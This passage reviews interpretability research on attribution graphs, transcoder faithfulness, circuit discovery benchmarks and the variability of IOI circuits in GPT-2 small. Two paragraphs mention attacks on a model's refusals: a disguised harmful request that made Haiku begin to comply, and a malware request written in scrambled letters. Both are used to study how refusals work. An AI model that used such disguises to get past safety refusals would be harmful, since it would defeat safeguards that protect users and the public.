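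Other researchers have taken up the method. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds attribution graphs for FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images from text, and compares the effects of one feature on another in the graphs with those in the original model. After pruning, its 86 graphs had a median of 310 nodes for image features and 493 for text features, too many for anyone to test each path by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping of features into supernodes. It starts from a finished graph, so it can save labour but can't correct a wrong edge.

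The same paper describes a study of rhyme planning by Hanna and Ameisen, which counts a model as planning only if it represents the rhyming word before writing it and that representation affects whether the word appears. Lindsey and colleagues had evidence on both points. For a line rhyming with "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before Haiku began the line. When they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or the CLT lacks some of the features.

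### Failed predictions and missing mechanisms

Interventions did not always have the effects predicted from the graphs. Haiku declines to say which sport a made-up person, Michael Batkin, plays. In the graph, features for unfamiliar names promote "can't answer" features, which lead to the refusal. Features for known answers suppress both. Activating the known-answer features made the model name a sport for Batkin, as predicted. But activating the unfamiliar-name features in a question about Michael Jordan did not make the model refuse. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they identified only part of the mechanism.

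The interventions failed less badly on arithmetic. Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one computing the last digit of the sum and the other its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

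In one jailbreak, the effect of an intervention depended on whether attention was held fixed. The prompt disguised a harmful request, so Haiku began to comply, then broke off at the start of its second sentence with "However, I cannot". In the graph, features for the start of a sentence promoted "However". When Lindsey and colleagues set these features to zero with attention fixed, the model mostly refused outright, without the "However". When they let attention respond, the model kept complying. The first result fits the graph, but the second suggests that these features help the model start refusing at all, by changing attention in a way the graph leaves out.

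Other graphs left out the mechanism entirely. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer but does not show why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list but omits the step in which the model picks the right year. Lindsey and colleagues describe the path from "small" to "large" in a prompt about opposites as a kind of counterexample to their method, because attention seems to produce a crucial interaction.

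Error terms can also hide a mechanism. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms, so the researchers could not tell what had triggered the refusal. Graphs also omit inactive features, although a model may invent an answer because its "can't answer" feature was suppressed. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from the successes.

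### Adding the causes of attention

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain why a head attends where it does. The score that determines how strongly a head at token $q$ attends to token $k$ is $x_q^\top W x_k$, where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at the two tokens and $W$ combines two of the head's weight matrices. If an SAE splits each stream into features with strengths $z$ and directions $d$, the score becomes

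$$x_q^\top W x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} z_i^{(q)} z_j^{(k)}\; d_i^\top W d_j .$$

Each term belongs to a pair of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to. Kamath and colleagues list the largest terms and compute how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, one set of heads records at "Sally" that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from these heads' input at "Sally", the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This required editing 3% to 10% of all heads. When they held attention fixed in the remaining heads, editing fewer than half as many was enough, a difference they attribute to the Hydra effect.

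In the prompt about opposites, suppressing "opposite" features at the last token made the model suggest synonyms of "small". On the multiple-choice question, the researchers confirmed their guess that heads attend to a "correct answer" feature, and moving this feature to another option changed the model's answer. They still could not tell how the model had computed which option was correct, because error terms obscured the inputs.

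Kamath and colleagues also used the extension to study how Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. They found no clear evidence for the expected method, in which the model recalls the banana's colour and compares it with the one in the question. Some heads attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and others when it doesn't. Swapping the "yellow" features for "red" ones in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

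To extend attribution graphs to attention, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, because the number of possible paths through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance between two transcoder features. This makes contributions through the MLP blocks nonlinear, so they may hold only for the prompt at hand. The formula also explains a head's score for only one token, but the head's attention to that token depends on how the score compares with those of all the other tokens.

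### Two transcoders, two graphs

CLT and PLT graphs both leave out attention, but they can also disagree about the MLP blocks. On one analogy prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the PLT graph. On another prompt, Ameisen and colleagues traced 61% of the influence on the answer back to the input tokens with a CLT and 37% with PLTs.

CLT paths are shorter partly because a model may strengthen the same information over successive layers. A PLT needs a new feature at each layer, while a CLT can represent the whole series with one. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the CLT replaces with features in layer 1. The PLT graph also contains a kind of loop, in which Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature and the two then reinforce each other over several layers. The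 CLT graph doesn't show this loop, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT is unfaithful here if the original model works the way the PLT graph shows.

### A transcoder that memorises

PLTs can also be wrong about a single block. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, presents an example as a preliminary note. The block to imitate computes the absolute value of each input number,

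$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i),$$

and a transcoder trained on random inputs finds these two features for every $i$. Olah then made one input, $p = (1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, appear repeatedly in the training data. With only 5% repetition, the transcoder learned an additional feature that was active on $p$ and wrote $p$ to the output. The ordinary features for the first three numbers also changed so that they were inactive on $p$.

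The original block treats $p$ like any other input, but the transcoder memorises it because the sparsity penalty favours one active feature over three, as with the combined squares in Othello. Olah found that more repetition and a stronger penalty both made such features more likely.

Suppose the memorising feature is $p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and no other feature is active. On $p$, the transcoder correctly returns $(1,1,1)$ in the first three places. If $x_1$ falls to 0.9, the original block returns $(0.9, 1, 1)$, but the transcoder returns $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$. Olah therefore proposes comparing their Jacobians, which measure how much each output changes with each input. Penalising the difference between the Jacobians during training removed the memorising feature in this example, although the ordinary features remained slightly distorted. A transcoder might still match the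 Jacobian with features that have large weights but are barely active. In models with superposition, an exact match may not be desirable.

### A planted circuit with two steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests CLTs on a network whose mechanism the researchers built by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true, and every input is $+1$ or $-1$. The first MLP block has four neurons,

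$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

and the second has one, $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$. If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and likewise for $c$ and $d$. The output $i$ is therefore 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed both blocks perfectly without activating any features in the second layer. Four first-layer features each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. Four others handled the false cases. PLTs trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly, but their second-layer features read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does.

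A single layer can do the whole job on these inputs. One way to write the shortcut is

$$i = \sum_{s,t\,\in\,\{+1,-1\}} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(s(a-b) + t(c-d) - 3\big).$$

If both pairs differ, exactly one of the four terms is $4-3 = 1$. Otherwise the sum inside each ReLU is at most $2-3 = -1$, and the output is 0.

The network itself doesn't use this shortcut. Without the second-layer neuron, nothing writes the answer, and cutting the connection between the two blocks also breaks the computation. An ordinary test of a CLT feature could miss the mistake. Take the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$, for which the answer is true, and the first-layer feature that recognises it:

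| Edit | Answer in the original network | Answer predicted from the CLT graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the feature | 0 | 0 |
| Set $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ to zero between the blocks | 0 | 1 |

A researcher removes the feature from the original network by subtracting what it writes to the first block's output and then running the second block on the result. The answer falls to 0 because the second block no longer receives the intermediate values it uses. The answer also falls to 0 in the CLT graph, but because the feature's direct contribution to it disappears. The edit between the blocks exposes the graph's error because the graph's answer doesn't depend on the intermediate values.

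The training objective favours the shortcut. For each feature, the penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use is proportional to

$$\tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec}}\|\,a\right),$$

where $a$ is the feature's activation, $c$ is a constant and $W_{\text{dec}}$ joins all the feature's output directions into one long vector. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers therefore has a norm of $\sqrt N$, not $N$. With two layers and $c \cdot a = 1$, one feature that writes to both costs $\tanh(\sqrt 2) \approx 0.89$, while two separate features cost $2\tanh(1) \approx 1.52$. The shortcut needs more features in total, but inactive features cost nothing.

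The researchers concede that this network makes shortcuts unusually easy, because 32 features per layer are enough to memorise all 16 inputs. A complete lookup table may be impossible in a language model, which could force the CLT to keep the intermediate steps.

### GPT-2, Gemma and the MIT licence

Two predictions of this explanation held in language models. In GPT-2 small, CLTs had far more active features in the first layer than in later ones, often over three times as many, while PLTs trained in the same way had similar numbers across layers. In graphs for several dozen prompts on Gemma-2-2B, the total contribution to the most probable next token, added up layer by layer, grew roughly evenly with PLTs. With a CLT, nearly all of it came from the first two layers.

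Neither result shows that the CLTs skip real steps. If a model computes a feature early and then repeats it in later layers, a faithful CLT should also concentrate its features in early layers.

The researchers then examined how Gemma-2-2B completes a phrase from the MIT licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The licence appears in a great many code files, and the model predicts "sell" with a probability of almost 100%. In the PLT graph, two groups of late features produce this prediction. One promotes every form of "sell", and the other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more verbs in the same form. On this graph, the model seems to combine general grammar with a small amount of memorised text. In the CLT graph, the features that promote "sell" connect mainly to features in the first two layers that detect particular tokens or are always active. This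 looks like pure memorisation, and the researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list features.

The researchers tested the verb-list features outside the licence. The features were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs and in none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them changed the prediction in the licence from "sell" to "selling" and switched verbs to the "-ing" form in a made-up licence that the model could not have memorised. These results are good evidence that the features represent something real in Gemma. They are weaker evidence about how the model normally completes the licence, because steering can change a word's form even if a memorised path usually determines it. The researchers accept that the CLT graph could be correct and that the intermediate step may be an artefact of the PLTs.

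The memorised path in the CLT graph may come from repetition in the training data as well as from the advantage of writing to many layers. The licence is a repeated data point much like Olah's $p$, so a transcoder could benefit from memorising it whether or not Gemma does.

Commenters on an early version of the study objected to its definition of faithfulness. One pointed out that a single layer can compute the planted function and asked whether the lost step matters. The researchers replied that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task, and the original took two steps. Another commenter cared about an unfaithful circuit only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on inputs other than $+1$ and $-1$. The shortcut formula above fails on some of these inputs. With $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 1$, the original gives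 $e = 2$ and $i = 1$, while every term of the shortcut is 0. The researchers agreed that the test was worthwhile but defended a stricter standard, because two different methods of multiplication can give the same product for all numbers.

Another objection was that the licence example shows only one missing feature. The researchers answered that the objective rewards such omissions in general, and said they were working on more cases. They preferred to fix the problem by penalising each layer's output direction separately, so that features no longer get a reduced penalty for writing to several layers. A commenter who had tried this on a Qwen 3 model saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers.

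To decide between the two graphs, the researchers recommend breaking the connection between an early layer and a later one in the original model, as in the toy network. If Gemma still predicted "sell" without what the later layers read from the verb list, that would support the CLT's account. If the prediction changed, the intermediate step in the PLT graph would be part of the computation. The first outcome would be harder to interpret, because the self-repair described earlier could restore the word through another path.

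## Circuit discovery methods tested on planted circuits

Researchers could tell which transcoder misrepresented the XOR network because they had built the network themselves. The same approach can test algorithms that search a model for circuits. A researcher plants a circuit in a model, runs the search and compares the edges it returns with the planted ones. The result still depends on how the researcher decides which edges belong to the planted circuit.

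### How the algorithms search

Circuit discovery algorithms treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. Each node has an edge to every later node, because later nodes read its output from the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. The user supplies clean prompts that elicit the behaviour and corrupted versions that change the relevant detail. In the Greater-Than task, the clean prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" should lead to a number above 17, and the corrupted prompt replaces 1517 with 1501.

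Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, which starts at the output and works backwards. At each node it tries to remove the incoming edges one at a time. To remove an edge, it gives the receiving node the sender's output on the corrupted prompt. It then computes the KL divergence $D$ between the predictions of the full model $G$ and those of the remaining graph $H$. This measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero if they are identical. The edge $e$ goes for good if

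$$D(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D(G \,\|\, H) < \tau ,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the user chooses. On Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. On the IOI task, it recovered the negative name movers only at very small thresholds.

ACDC needs at least one run of the model for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) tested in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates the effect of all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. The score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

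$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L ,$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt. The circuit consists of the $k$ edges with the largest scores in absolute value.

A gradient describes only what happens close to the clean activation. Suppose the loss is $L(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - z)$ for a single activation $z$, which is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching raises the loss from 0 to 1. But the function is flat at $z = 2$, so EAP computes $(0 - 2) \times 0 = 0$ and discards the edge. With KL divergence as the loss, EAP scores every edge zero, because the unpatched model matches itself exactly and the divergence is therefore at its minimum, where all its gradients are zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy avoided this by using a different measure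 for each task.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replaced the single gradient with an average over $m$ points on a straight line between the corrupted and the clean prompt:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right).$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts. The method, called EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), blends them before running the model, and the paper uses $m = 5$. If the activation in the example changes linearly with the blend, its values at the five points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is $-1$ at the first two and 0 at the others, which averages to $-0.4$. The score is then $(-2) \times (-0.4) = 0.8$, close to the true effect of 1.

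On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found circuits at least as faithful as those from EAP. Scoring each edge by actually patching it sometimes gave better circuits than either method. Hanna and colleagues also found that a circuit can share most of its components with a known circuit and still reproduce the model's behaviour poorly.

### Two ways to plant a circuit

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The model carries out the program exactly, so its circuit follows from the code. But it looks little like a trained model, because most of its weights and activations are zero and it has no superposition.

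In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary transformers to follow a given circuit. They started from interchange intervention training, which assigns each step of a program to a head or MLP block. During training, they replaced the value of one step in the program with its value from another input, made the same swap in the assigned component, and penalised the transformer if its output differed from the program's.

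This leaves the unassigned components unchecked. Suppose the program computes $3x + 2$ and the assigned component does so correctly, while two unassigned components write $x$ and $-x$. These cancel, so the transformer passes every test. But if a researcher runs the model on $x = 1$ and patches the component that writes $x$ with its value for $x = 5$, the output changes from 5 to 9. A search would correctly identify that component as important, although the planted circuit doesn't include it. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues therefore added a second penalty for any change in the output when they swap the activation of an unassigned component. They trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until both kinds of swap always gave the right answer on held-out inputs.

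The benchmark contains 86 such models. One follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit, and the rest come from Tracr-style programs. The models' weights are distributed much more like those of ordinarily trained models than Tracr's are.

### How the methods rank

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues scored each method on the 16 main models by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a planted edge above one that was not planted. They also tested subnetwork probing (SP), which uses gradient descent to learn which components or edges to keep, trading off the circuit's size against how closely it matches the full model. ACDC did significantly better than EAP, which did poorly, and than both the component and edge versions of SP. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen score from the component version of SP about 74% of the time ($p \approx 0.0004$). The tests found no significant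 difference between EAP-IG and ACDC. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, but 16 models may be too few to reveal a moderate difference.

EAP did poorly here, although "Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" (Syed, Rager and Conmy) found that it did well when its circuits were compared with ones that people had found by hand. How the planted models were trained may explain the difference. Their gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until every intervention test was perfect, and EAP depends on gradients at a single point.

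Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran four methods on ten InterpBench models and on four tasks in pretrained language models. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than, completing Python documentation (Docstring) and completing acronyms. They ran each method 30 times per task and required each circuit to be the same size as the known or published one, which they call the reference. The table gives the percentage of the circuits' answers on new prompts that matched the full model's or, for Greater-Than, were valid years. The first column is the average for the ten models with planted circuits.

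| Circuit | Planted models | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstring | Acronym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 34.0 | 87.7 |
| EAP | 86.7 | 90.5 | 95.8 | 27.9 | 84.3 |
| EAP-IG | 99.9 | 98.1 | 99.7 | 34.5 | 83.0 |
| ACDC | 97.9 | 94.7 | 98.7 | 36.0 | 85.5 |
| Edge version of SP | 98.2 | 85.6 | 99.8 | 37.2 | 33.1 |

The edge version of SP comes second on the planted models but far behind the other methods on the acronyms task. No method leads on all four pretrained tasks. EAP's low average on the planted models comes from two of the ten, where it scored 25.8% and 59.1%. It scored above 95% on the other eight, and it had no similarly large drop relative to the reference on the pretrained tasks.

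On all ten planted models, the circuit found by EAP-IG agreed with the full model at least as well as the planted circuit did. Agreement with the full model therefore can't establish that a search has found the planted circuit, because a different set of edges of the same size can agree just as well.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) covers four tasks and five models. Attribution methods, which include EAP, and mask-learning methods were best at locating circuits. A second track tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries a given variable. Distributed alignment search, which learns a direction to patch, did best there, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on this benchmark. The competition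 scored circuits by the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and entrants improved their scores by combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects.

### A planted circuit still needs a definition

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two Tracr models. It did poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuit perfectly, at any threshold above zero, when it replaced them with zeros. Miller and colleagues traced the difference to how the correct circuit was defined.

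One of the two models computes, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". For the input a, x, b, x it returns 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5. It has two layers with one head each, but uses only the first MLP block and the second head. The second head has an edge directly from the input, from which it uses only the position of each token. If the search replaces the activation on this edge with its value for another input, such as x, x, b, a, the positions are still 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the output doesn't change and the search removes the edge. If it replaces the activation with zeros, the position information is lost, the model fails and the search keeps the edge.

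Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the true circuit. That is correct under zero ablation, but their main experiments searched with corrupted activations. Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit as the edges that matter when the replacement activations come from other inputs. With this definition, ACDC, SP and a third method, which ranks components by a gradient estimate, recovered both circuits perfectly. Miller and colleagues also changed SP and the third method to score edges instead of whole components, which may explain part of their improvement. ACDC already tested edges, so this doesn't explain its different result.

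Whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on how the task is defined, which no measurement can settle. Zero ablation is right if the task includes working out the positions, and resample ablation is right if the positions are taken for granted. Miller and colleagues draw the same distinction for IOI, where zero ablation suits a circuit meant to include whatever makes GPT-2 produce a name at all, and mean ablation suits one meant to explain how it chooses between two names.

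InterpBench's circuits also depend on the kind of ablation. When Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues used mean ablation, only the planted components affected the output, but under zero ablation other components did too. They suggest that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, while noting that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The training procedure could explain the difference, because its second penalty stops unassigned components from varying in ways that change the answer but lets them add a constant. Mean ablation keeps that constant, while zero ablation removes it.

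In trained models, the way researchers average scores can matter as much as the ablation. If the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 1, then dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 67%, while averaging the per-prompt ratios of 50% and 200% gives 125%. Miller and colleagues found that this choice alone substantially raised the score of the published IOI circuit. In response to such findings, the software that Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports six diagnostics for each circuit instead of one score.

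### Noising, denoising and logic gates

Heimersheim and Nanda showed that noising and denoising can disagree about a component that feeds into an AND or an OR gate, for example when both of the gate's inputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this disagreement to work out which kind of gate is present. It also adds a third kind, the ADDER, whose output is the sum of its inputs.

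| Gate | Clean output | Clean run, one input corrupted | Corrupted output | Corrupted run, one input restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Corrupting one input (noising) changes the output of every gate except OR, and restoring one input (denoising) changes the output of every gate except AND. Identifying the gate therefore takes both experiments. An edge found only by noising leads to an AND gate, one found only by denoising leads to an OR gate, and one found by both leads to an ADDER.

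Chen and colleagues checked the rule on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. For OR gates, removing one edge had little effect and removing two had more. For AND gates, removing the second edge added little to the damage from the first. For ADDER gates, the damage grew with each edge. Removing pairs gives better evidence than removing single edges, because the rule is partly based on single-edge effects that noising had already measured.

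ACDC and EAP miss inputs to OR gates in different ways. In a noising search, ACDC removes the first input it tries because doing so changes nothing, and then has to keep the second, so the surviving input depends on the search order. EAP misses both inputs if the gate computes $\min(1, A + B)$, because the gate is flat around the clean values of 1 and 1 and both gradients are zero. EAP-IG should do better because both inputs rise together from 0 to 1 on its path, and the gate responds until each reaches 0.5. With five steps, each input gets a score of 0.4 in absolute value.

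Partial recovery of OR gates also makes results unstable. Chen and colleagues ran each method with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For 1,000-edge circuits on IOI, ACDC circuits differed on 21.8 more edges with noising alone than with noising and denoising combined. The increase was 89.6 edges for a method that learns a mask and 4.7 for EAP. Removing the circuits found with both noising and denoising also did more damage to the task, and these circuits were not noticeably less faithful. The inputs to OR gates in the IOI circuit almost always did the same job, which is consistent with backup heads causing self-repair.

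The rule requires noising and denoising to return about the same number of edges. Otherwise, an ADDER edge that just misses one of the two lists looks like part of an AND or OR gate. The rule also has no category for XOR. If both inputs of an XOR gate change from 1 to 0, the output is 0 before and after, but changing either input alone makes it 1. Both experiments would find the edges, so the rule would call the gate an ADDER.

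### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Search algorithms and their users choose between circuits by faithfulness, so Geng and colleagues tested whether the more faithful of two given circuits is the better one. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size that the same method had found for the same task. On one set of prompts, they computed the usual faithfulness score, the negative KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the circuit, replacing the activations on every excluded edge with ones from other prompts. On a separate set, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score agrees with the model less often.

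On the four pretrained tasks, the score misranked 15.9% of pairs for EAP, 24.4% for EAP-IG, 20.6% for ACDC and 13.2% for the edge version of SP. On the planted models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%. In the misranked pairs from the pretrained tasks, choosing the worse circuit lowered agreement by an average of 0.87 to 1.96 percentage points, depending on the method, so many of the mistakes were between circuits of nearly equal quality. Geng and colleagues measured agreement using the same kind of replacement activations, so the "worse" circuit is worse at imitating the model under this intervention but may not be further from the model's real mechanism.

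Some misranking comes from the two measures themselves. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 on each of two prompts. Circuit A gives it 0.6 on both prompts, while circuit B gives it 0.9 on one and 0.48 on the other. A's most likely answer matches the model's on both prompts, while B's matches on only one. But the average KL divergence is 0.226 for A and 0.200 for B, so B scores better on faithfulness.

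Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit normally take input from components outside it. When a test replaces those inputs, the components inside operate under conditions that don't occur in the intact model, and the score favors whichever circuit works better under those conditions. When they altered the published Greater-Than circuit to create candidates of equal size, the score misranked 4.4% of candidate pairs if the replacements were activations from other prompts and 53.4% if they were zeros (zero ablation). With zeros, the preferred circuit did 25.5 points worse on average. On one planted model, zero ablation ranked an altered circuit above the planted one in 71.7% of comparisons, although those altered circuits' rate of agreement with the model was 61 points lower on average.

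The explanation was tested on 100 misranked pairs by restoring the intact model's signals on some of the excluded edges, with up to 50 random selections of edges for each pair. In 96 cases, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both the original prompts and new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded edges was enough. The replaced signals evidently can decide which circuit ranks higher. It is less clear how often distortion causes the misranking, because the same search might also reverse correct rankings.

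### Do the results carry over to trained models?

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues regard their benchmark as a worst case for circuit discovery, because they think a method that can't find circuits in such small models won't give faithful results in large ones. The EAP results are evidence against this. If EAP fails because planted models have unusually small gradients, its failures are weak evidence of how it would do on a model with ordinary gradients.

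Success on planted models is also weak evidence, because their training removes some of the difficulties found in ordinary trained models. When a researcher swaps the activation of an assigned component, a planted model must change its answer as the program does. A backup component that restored the old answer would break this rule, so training discourages backups that aren't part of the program. Each InterpBench model also performs only one task, while a language model runs many computations through the same components. Misranking was indeed more common in the pretrained models. With all methods pooled, it affected 18.0% of pairs in those models, compared with 8.7% in the planted ones.

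The specific failures are more likely than the rankings to carry over from planted to trained models. EAP will miss an edge wherever the loss is flat at the clean activation, and a noising search that removes edges one at a time will miss part of an OR gate, whether a compiler or gradient descent produced the weights. How much each failure hurts a method depends on how often the model has such structures, which differs between planted and trained models. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues propose planting several circuits in each model to make the benchmark more realistic. It would also be useful to add a model with a planted backup, to test the searches on a structure they are known to miss.

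## One task, many circuits: indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has no planted circuit for the IOI task, so researchers have no known answer to check a search against. They can only compare one search with another, and two searches may find different circuits just because their settings differ. Many researchers still write of "the IOI circuit" as if there were only one. Such phrases assume that each function of a network has a single, or nearly single, privileged mechanism, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis.

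### One search, thousands of settings

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much the circuit found changes with the settings, partly for legal reasons. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file documentation that covers the system's general logic. A circuit would be useful evidence only if a second competent analyst, using the same model and tool, would file a compatible one.

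Every option in the study came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Method of scoring edges | 7 |
| Type of ablation | 7 |
| Source of corrupted prompts | 4 |
| Measure for judging the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold that sets the circuit's size | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

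Only five of the ablations use corrupted prompts, so there are $5 \times 4 + 2 = 22$ combinations of ablation and corruption, and 18,480 specifications in all. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced 3,218 distinct circuits.

Mahale compared circuits by their Jaccard overlap, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If one circuit has 4 edges, another has 6 and they share 2, the overlap is 2/8, or 25%.

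A fixed program then turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file. It recorded whether the circuit lay mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications lead to different statements:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)},$$

where $N$ is the number of specifications and $n_c$ is the number that led to statement $c$. Suppose five specifications give "early" twice and "late" three times. Of the 10 possible pairs, 1 agrees on "early" and 3 agree on "late", so 6 disagree and $F$ is 0.6.

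The median pair of circuits overlapped by 4%, and the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the specifications, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. Mahale proposes that a statement is fit to file only if a large enough share of defensible specifications leads to it. The loosest threshold in the study was 80%, about twice the share for the most common statement. Agreeing on one measure for judging circuits lowered the flip rate to 59.4%, while agreeing on any other single choice lowered it by at most about 3 percentage points.

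### How much depends on circuit size

The circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, which is almost a third of the edges in the model. This range lowers the overlap figures, because the overlap can't exceed the size of the smaller circuit divided by that of the larger. A 10-edge circuit inside a 10,000-edge circuit has an overlap of 0.1%. Given the sizes that Mahale reports, about 47% of pairs could not overlap by more than 4% even if one circuit contained the other. The median of 4% is therefore poor evidence that the circuits have little in common.

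Circuit size also explains some of the contradiction between the "early layers" and "late layers" statements. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges led to the same statement, which the counts imply was "early layers, distributed". The "late layers, sparse" statements came from much smaller circuits, some of which could lie inside the large ones. Mahale therefore also compared circuits of equal size with each other and with random sets of edges of the same size.

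| Edges | Circuits found | Flip rate, found circuits | Flip rate, random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 489 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 519 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0 | 0 |

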